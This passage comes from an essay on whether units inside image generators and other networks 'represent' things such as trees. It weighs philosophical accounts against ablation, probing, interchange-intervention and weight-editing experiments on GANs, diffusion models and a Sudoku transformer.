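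Correlation can't supply the missing standard. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. Since information in this sense can't be false, a theory that allows for error has to add something, such as a function that the state can perform badly.

### A description or an instruction?

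The difficulty might come from treating the units as descriptions. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that philosophers have focused on states that describe the world and neglected states that direct what a system does. A blueprint, for example, specifies where a builder should put a wall before the wall exists. Instructions are satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false. If tree units instruct later layers to draw a tree, it is no problem that they act before the tree exists.

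The forced doors are a useful test case because the later layers almost never draw a door when someone switches on the door units in the sky. On the descriptive reading, layer4 describes the scene that the generator is composing, and the experimenter has added a false detail to that description. The detail has little influence because the later layers draw the scene from the whole description. On the instructing reading, the experimenter has given an instruction to draw a door, and the later layers did not produce one.

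Both readings fit the result, but they differ over which part of the generator is at fault. If the units' activity is a description, it is wrong about the scene. If it is an instruction, it can't be false, and the fault lies with the later layers for not carrying it out. Training gives no reason to fault the later layers, since it rewards convincing pictures and an empty sky is more convincing than a sky with a door. This slightly favours the descriptive reading, though a sensible builder would also ignore a blueprint that put a door in mid-air. A better test case would be door units that became active in the sky without an experimenter's interference, because the generator would then have produced the mistake itself.

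Another problem with the instructing reading is that some states reliably cause a behaviour without instructing anything to do it. Ward calls these states triggers, and gives the example of a nerve cell in the spinal cord whose firing makes a muscle contract. She argues that a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about the same outcome through different behaviours, so that it helps explain how the system reaches that outcome under varying conditions.

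The door units do fairly well by this standard. The same forced values produce a door that suits each building, so the later layers must respond differently in each case. But almost any change at layer4 will have different effects in different pictures. To tell an instruction from a trigger, we need to know whether these differences help produce the door or only result from combining the same signal with different surroundings.

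### Depth and foreground in a diffusion model

An error is easier to define in a diffusion model, because at each step after the first the network receives a partly finished picture, and its activity could misrepresent what is already there. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked inside Stable Diffusion for information about which pixels belong to the main object and how far away each part of the scene is. The model had received no depth information during training.

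Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept the 617 suitable ones. Two existing programs marked the main object in each finished picture and estimated its depth. They then trained separate linear probes, one for each layer and step, on the model's self-attention layers, which exchange information between positions in the picture. They used 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

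For the main object, they measured the overlap between the probe's outline A and the program's outline B with the Dice coefficient,

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 for a perfect match. For depth, they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. As a control, they trained the same probes on a model with random weights.

| | Main object (Dice) | Depth (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
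| Trained model, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained model, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Random model, step 15 (best result) | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The information is there early. By step 2, a probe could outline the main object, although the program that marks objects still found nothing in the noisy picture. The depth program failed on the unfinished pictures until step 11.

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same, and during the first five steps they adjusted the model's activity until the probe placed the object at the new position. Over 1,855 attempts, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. In a similar experiment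 with depth, the median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02.

This is better evidence of use than the tree removals, because the object appears where the experimenters chose. The edit was adjusted only to change the probe's output, so the picture could easily have stayed the same. This makes the result more convincing than an edit with so many adjustable numbers would normally be, given what Wang and Veitch showed for language models. A random change of the same size would have been a stricter comparison than the unaltered pictures.

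It is less certain that the model represents depth itself. Objects in focus are often nearer than a blurred background, so some of the activity might represent sharpness instead. When Chen and colleagues added a second object and increased its depth, it became blurred or smaller in some pictures. However, to match perspective, they had also shrunk distant objects in the depth map they imposed, so the smaller size isn't independent evidence.

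The timing also bears on whether the activity reflects where the object is or helps put it there. Probes find the object about as well at step 15 as at step 5, but Chen and colleagues could not effectively move it by changing the activity late in the process. The early activity seems to help determine where the object goes, while the late activity may mostly reflect a picture that already contains it. Alternatively, too few steps may remain to redraw the object. Either way, probes can work equally well on activity that affects the picture very differently.

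Gyeongnyeon Kim and colleagues independently found depth information in another diffusion model, also early on, but with a more complex, nonlinear probe. They used this information to make pictures more geometrically consistent.

### Trees, foliage or something in front of the wall?

We can't say when a unit is wrong without knowing what it is supposed to represent. If the tree units stand for trees, it is a mistake for them to be active on a hedge. If they stand for foliage, it isn't. The published results allow several contents, because a typical church picture has a leafy tree next to the building that hides part of a wall. Less typical pictures would separate them:

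| Picture | Trees | Foliage texture | Green clutter beside buildings | Something in front of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leafless tree in front of a church | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Leafy tree alone in a field | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Hedge beside a church | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| White van in front of a church | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

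There is no way to request these pictures from the church generator, so one would have to search its output for them, then record the units' activity and switch the units off. If the hedge disappeared along with the trees, "foliage" would be a better label for the units than "trees".

When Bau and colleagues turned on tree units in new places, the generator drew trees and not vans, which is some evidence against the idea that these units signal only an unspecified obstacle. But if trees are what most often stands in front of churches in the training photographs, later layers might draw a tree whenever they receive such a signal.

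If the generator never draws a leafless tree, no such picture can show whether the units represent trees or foliage, and there might be no fact about which they represent. Similar disputes are common in psychology, where researchers can agree on what an organism responds to and how it behaves but still disagree about what it represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of mirror neurons, brain cells that might represent other people's goals or only their patterns of action.

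### Causes and parts of a mechanism

The claim that the units cause trees is better supported than the claim that they represent trees. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's account, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Ablation at layer4 comes close to such an intervention. But a unit with the same value in every picture also counts as a cause if zeroing it removes trees.

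Woodward's notion of causal specificity helps separate such cases. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what you hear, but the dial is more specific because different settings correspond to different stations. Forcing door units on at different positions of the 8 by 8 grid puts doors in different places, at least on buildings, so the units are specific about location. They are much less specific about the doors' appearance, which depends on the surroundings. We don't know whether intermediate values of the tree units would produce smaller or sparser trees.

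Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposes a further test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and vice versa. Neuroscientists check the first direction when they stimulate a brain region and observe behaviour, and the second when they give someone a task and observe the region.

Ablation and insertion provide the first half of the evidence for the GAN, by showing that changing the tree units changes whether trees appear. For the second half, an experimenter would have to change the random vector so that the generator draws a tree, then check whether the tree units become active. Dissection comes close, because it shows that the units tend to be active where trees appear across many random vectors. But pictures with and without trees also differ in other ways. Perhaps churches with trees are more often in the countryside.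 A better test would use pairs of vectors whose pictures differ only in one tree. A unit would fail this test if its value were constant or if it were equally active in every outdoor scene.

Even if the units passed both halves of the test, that would not make them representations. The heart passes both halves, since stopping it stops the circulation, and making someone run speeds up the heart and the circulation. The heart is clearly part of the mechanism that distributes oxygen, but as Ward notes, it would be strange to say that its contractions represent a command to distribute oxygen.

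### Is use enough, and do we need the word?

*Representation in large language models* rejects the requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should help explain a system's failures, but success and failure also depend on how the system uses a representation, not just on its accuracy. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them, and a perfect map will mislead a driver who always holds it the wrong way round. For a state to represent a feature, the paper instead requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting this information enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

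The tree units would probably pass the paper's test, because they carry information about trees and switching them off reduces trees across thousands of different pictures. However, the paper's account covers only states that are supposed to fit the world, not states that the world is supposed to fit, so it supports calling the tree units representations only if they describe something. The account also doesn't settle whether the units represent trees or foliage, because they could play a causal role in drawing both.

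One could drop these restrictions and say that a unit represents trees if it is used in any way to produce them in the output. The philosopher William Ramsey complains that much of the field already uses "representation" this loosely, to mean only something that plays a causal role between input and output. The tree units do represent trees on that definition, but saying so adds nothing to the result of the ablation.

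Some philosophers accept a version of that conclusion. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan holds that the physical states that serve as representations are real, but that we assign them content for practical purposes. On this view, the generator's units and their effects would be real, and "tree" would be a description that researchers choose because it is useful. Shea thinks that explanations in neuroscience would be much poorer without content, because content connects brain activity to the things in the environment that an organism reacts to and acts on. This is a good reason to talk about representation in animals, but a weaker one for the church generator, which reacts only to random numbers and is connected to real trees mainly through the photographs it was trained on.

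The word "represents" could still be useful if it summarised what the units do in many different pictures and helped us predict what they would do in new ones. Saying that the units represent trees suggests, for example, that they should be active on a leafless tree and that removing them should leave the hedge intact. But we can make the same predictions by saying that the units contribute to trees of every kind and to little else, and this description includes everything we need to understand or edit the generator. Bau and colleagues' results don't yet establish even this plainer claim.

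## Which further tests would turn an edit into an explanation?

If we know that switching off 20 units removes about half of the tree pixels, we can predict what will happen when we switch them off again. An explanation should also predict the results of interventions nobody has tried. To do that, it has to describe how the units get their values and how later layers use them.

We know all the church generator's weights, so a computer can find the result of any intervention by running it. An explanation has to get the same results from something much simpler. Similarly, Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out a whole language model as a giant mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the goal of this kind of research as translating a network's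 computations into algorithms that people can understand.

### Swapping activity between pictures

A simple algorithm for drawing one patch of a church picture could use two yes-or-no variables, T (is there a tree here?) and B (is there a building here?). If T is 1, it draws a tree. If T is 0 and B is 1, it draws a wall. If both are 0, it draws open ground. The hypothesis is that the tree units of layer4 hold T, that another group of units holds B, and that the later layers follow this rule.

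An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis by moving activity from one picture, the source, into another, the base:

1. Run the generator on two latent vectors and record the values of layer4 for both.
2. Run the base again, but give its tree units the values they had at that patch in the source.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base's T with the source's T and work out what it now draws.
4. Check whether the generator drew the same thing.
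5. Repeat this for many pairs of pictures, and do the same for B.

The algorithm makes a definite prediction for every pair:

| Base | Source | After swapping T | After swapping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wall (T = 0, B = 1) | Tree in a field (T = 1, B = 0) | Tree | Open ground |
| Tree in a field (T = 1, B = 0) | Bare wall (T = 0, B = 1) | Open ground | Tree (no change) |
| Bare wall (T = 0, B = 1) | Open ground (T = 0, B = 0) | Wall (no change) | Open ground |

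Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that turn out as predicted. If all swaps do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the generator, meaning that intervening on the algorithm's variables always has the same result as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

Ablation covers only one of these cases, where T changes from 1 to 0, and it sets the units to a value they might never take in an ordinary run. Swapping also tests more of the generator, because the first part, h, produced the source's values in an ordinary run. High accuracy would therefore be evidence both that h sets the units correctly and that later layers use them, the two directions that Craver's test requires.

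The algorithm also predicts what happens to walls behind trees. We could start with a tree in a field and give its building units the values from a bare wall. The tree should stay. If we then gave the tree units the values from open ground, the algorithm predicts that a wall would appear, although the field around the tree would favour more field. That result would show that the later layers can keep track of a building behind a tree, but we still wouldn't know whether h normally puts one there.

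Even with perfect accuracy, the algorithm still wouldn't describe how h computes T and B from 512 random numbers, because it starts with T and B. Describing that would require adding variables for earlier layers and testing them with swaps in those layers.

A swap is much less informative without an algorithm to test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classifier on the sound of rain, but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. Doing this in any of the first three blocks changed the classifier's answer to "vacuum cleaner". Those outputs evidently carry enough information to determine the answer, but the swap doesn't show what that information is or how the network uses it.

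### Exchanging parts of generated faces

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, swapped activity between generated pictures in the same year that Bau and colleagues published their first ablations. They had no labels for the units. Instead, they swapped one unit at a time between random pairs of pictures and measured how much each pixel changed:

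IM = E|x_swapped − x|.

The result is the unit's influence map. The absolute value matters because a swap might make a pixel 30 steps brighter in one pair and 30 steps darker in another. The plain average would then be 0, even though the pixel changed by 30 steps each time.

They then grouped units whose maps covered similar regions and swapped whole groups. In two simple face generators, three groups gave the clearest results, one each for the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the face group put the second person's features into the first picture but kept the first person's hair. When they repeated the grouping on different subsets of units, more than 90% of the shared units ended up in the same group. With four groups, this agreement dropped considerably.

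The method also worked on better generators. In one, a swap transferred hair from one face to another and only mildly affected the FID. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, combining a koala picture with a teddy bear picture could produce a teddy bear in a tree.

These swaps are better evidence of what a group of units ordinarily does than zeroing the group would be. They show that the group carries differences between pictures, such as differences in a person's hair, while zeroing mainly shows what happens without the group.

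Swapping can still create unnatural activity, however. Besserve and colleagues call a group of units modular if any values it can take can occur with any values of the other units. Swapping a modular group always gives a picture that the generator could have produced without the swap. Door units probably don't meet this condition, since h activates them mostly where doors belong. Moving their values into the sky would create an unusual combination, even though each value occurs naturally somewhere.

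The influence maps also show only where a group has an effect, not what the effect is. This is less of a problem for cropped photographs of faces, where the eyes and hair are in roughly the same places. Trees can appear almost anywhere in a church picture, so a tree unit and a grass unit could have very similar maps. In the better face generator, swaps had a noticeable effect only when Besserve and colleagues made them in two successive layers. They also chose the number of groups by hand and did not specify in advance what each swap should produce, so their results suggest an algorithm but don't test it.

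### Changing a rule in the weights

Swapping tests what a group of units carries. To rewrite a generator, Bau and colleagues instead changed the weights of one layer, which they treat as a memory of what to draw in each context. They add Λdᵀ to the weights, which changes the layer's output for a context, represented by a key k, in proportion to dᵀk.

The choice of d determines which other contexts the edit affects. Suppose a key has only two numbers, and that tower tops have the key (1, 0) and roof edges have (0.6, 0.8). With d = (1, 0), dᵀk is 1 for tower tops and 0.6 for roof edges, so an edit meant for towers would spill over onto roofs. Bau and colleagues instead use

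d = C⁻¹k*,

where k* is the key they want to change and C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys that the layer normally receives. For these two keys, this gives d = (1, −0.75). Now dᵀk is still 1 for tower tops, but it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for roof edges. A real layer receives far more keys than it has dimensions, so some spillover remains, but this choice minimises the total squared change to the layer's output for the other keys.

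They tested the method by turning the domes in a StyleGAN2 church generator into spires or trees. They measured the share of dome pixels that changed as intended, and also how much the rest of the picture changed, on a perceptual scale where 0 means no change:

| What the edit may change | Domes to spires | Change elsewhere | Domes to trees | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, only in directions set by the keys | 92.0% | 0.02 | 48.7% | 0.03 |
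| One layer, in any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| All weights in the generator | 41.2% | 0.36 | 10.2% | 0.31 |

The most restricted edit worked best, which is good evidence that the layer's input marks domes consistently across pictures. Ablating dome units could not show this as directly, because ablation does not test whether a single connection between a context and a pattern accounts for domes in general.

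The watermark experiment also suggests that whole units are not always the best pieces to change. Zeroing 30 units removed the watermark from one picture, and Bau and colleagues based their edit on that result. The edit also removed watermarks that zeroing had left in other pictures. Apparently a direction in the layer's input picked out the watermarks better than the units did.

But the edit replaces a step without describing it, so we still don't have an account of how the original generator draws a dome. The edit also has a lot of freedom, because Λ contains 2,304 adjustable numbers in the layer that Bau and colleagues use as an example. And a successful edit to one layer doesn't show that the layer stored the rule, as Hase and colleagues found for facts in language models. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) therefore overstates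 the results when it says that they "clearly show the generation process".

Later work has mostly used the idea to repair models. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) makes a classifier treat wooden wheels like ordinary ones. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) builds on the same view of a layer as a memory.

One could test the supposed rule directly by leaving the weights unchanged and copying the key from a tower top onto a plain roof. If the layer connects that key with domes, a dome should appear there. A missing dome would be harder to interpret, because later layers might suppress a dome in that spot, as they suppress doors in the sky.

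### Two correct moves on one Sudoku board

A more convincing ablation comes from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to fill in one digit at a time. In its last layer they found 91 neurons that each become active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, with one or two neurons for each of the 81 cells.

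The weights suggest that each of these neurons makes the network fill one particular cell now. The neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell about equally and hardly affects other cells, so it can't be what determines the digit. Earlier layers have usually done that already, since the correct digit ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of cases before the last layer's neurons act.

If this is right, ablating a cell's neurons should stop the network from filling that cell without affecting another cell that is equally ready to fill. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards that each had two such cells. They set the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill to their average activity. The probability of that move fell by 0.59, and its score, the number that the network converts into a probability, fell by 11.4. The other move's score rose by 0.66. (The score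 is the better measure of side effects because probabilities add up to 1, so the second move's probability would go up anyway when the first one's fell.)

They also found that the network's middle layers record which digits are already present in each row, column and 3 by 3 box. To check that the network uses this record, they took a board and the same board one move later, and copied the signals for the new digit's row, column and box from the later board into the earlier one. The network's preferred move changed in about 99% of cases. When they copied the signals in layer 3 or 4, the new move was legal on the original board about three quarters of the time.

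This account of the Sudoku neurons is much closer to a mechanism than the tree experiments, because it connects what the neurons receive to what they do and predicts the result of removing them. It is still incomplete because Kniazev and Fijalkow can't explain how the network's attention heads select which parts of the board to read. Their task was also easier because Sudoku has exact rules, so they knew which variables to look for. The Sudoku neurons are in the last layer, and the weights almost guarantee that removing them won't affect other cells, whereas the tree units have 11 more convolutional layers after them.

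A similar control is possible in the church generator, where a hedge in the same picture as a tree could serve as the second cell.

### Swaps that succeed too easily

Researchers often don't know which units hold a variable, so they train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activity into new coordinates. They then swap one or more of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back.

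If the map can be any reversible function, a successful swap doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity. The map can then identify the input from the activity and arrange the coordinates to suit the algorithm, even if the network doesn't compute it. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which couldn't work out who receives something in a sentence. The swaps still reached 100% accuracy on that task.

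Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but these can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that supposedly uses a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman". No competent model does this, but a swap can make it look as if one does.

Suppose the model records gender as g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". It also records number as n, which leads to a plural verb if it is above 0. Both words are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. Now let the map use the coordinates g + n and g − n:

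| | g + n | g − n | g | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Man, with g + n from "woman" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the swap, n is above 0 and the verb becomes plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb's number, but the map has connected the two.

They found what seems to be a real case of a misleading swap when a language model adds numbers. To add 27 and 64, one has to carry a 1, because 7 + 4 = 11. If a model keeps track of this, swapping in the "no carry" signal from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. They trained a map on the language model Llama 3.1 that made such swaps work well. Then they ablated the two dimensions that the map used. The model still answered 98.8% of additions correctly, compared with 99.1% before, so it hardly seemed to need them. This is strong evidence that the swap was misleading,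 but they note that it isn't conclusive, because other components might have compensated for the ablation.

Researchers disagree about when such a swap is misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that some swaps create an illusion by using directions that have no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that this alone doesn't make a swap misleading, because a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object to a swap when its map connects two things that the model handles independently. They acknowledge that independence is hard to define in a real network, and that a spurious match doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the model may still represent the variable in some other way.

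For the tree units, it would be best to start by swapping whole units, without a trained map. Each tree unit would then receive only the value it had in the source picture, so it couldn't pick up a signal from an unrelated unit, as n did from g. But if the generator encodes trees in mixtures of units, the test could fail even if the simple algorithm were correct.

None of the following tests would require retraining the church generator:

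| Test | What a good result would establish for the tree units | Is there a published result? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched alternatives: search for equally effective units that don't match trees | Trees depend on these units more than on others | Not for trees. For ski resorts, Bau and colleagues compared the top 20 classifier units with the other 492. |
| Several replacement values | The trees vanish because their signal is gone, not because zero is an unusual value | Not for trees. The published removals use zero. |
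| Side effects: count all other objects | The units affect trees and little else | Only a description and example pictures |
| Exchange between images | The units' ordinary values help determine whether later layers draw a tree | Not for tree units. Besserve and colleagues exchanged groups of units in other generators. |
| Predictions on new interventions | A simple algorithm, such as the one with T and B, describes how later layers use the units | Not for trees. Kniazev and Fijalkow come closest, with Sudoku. |
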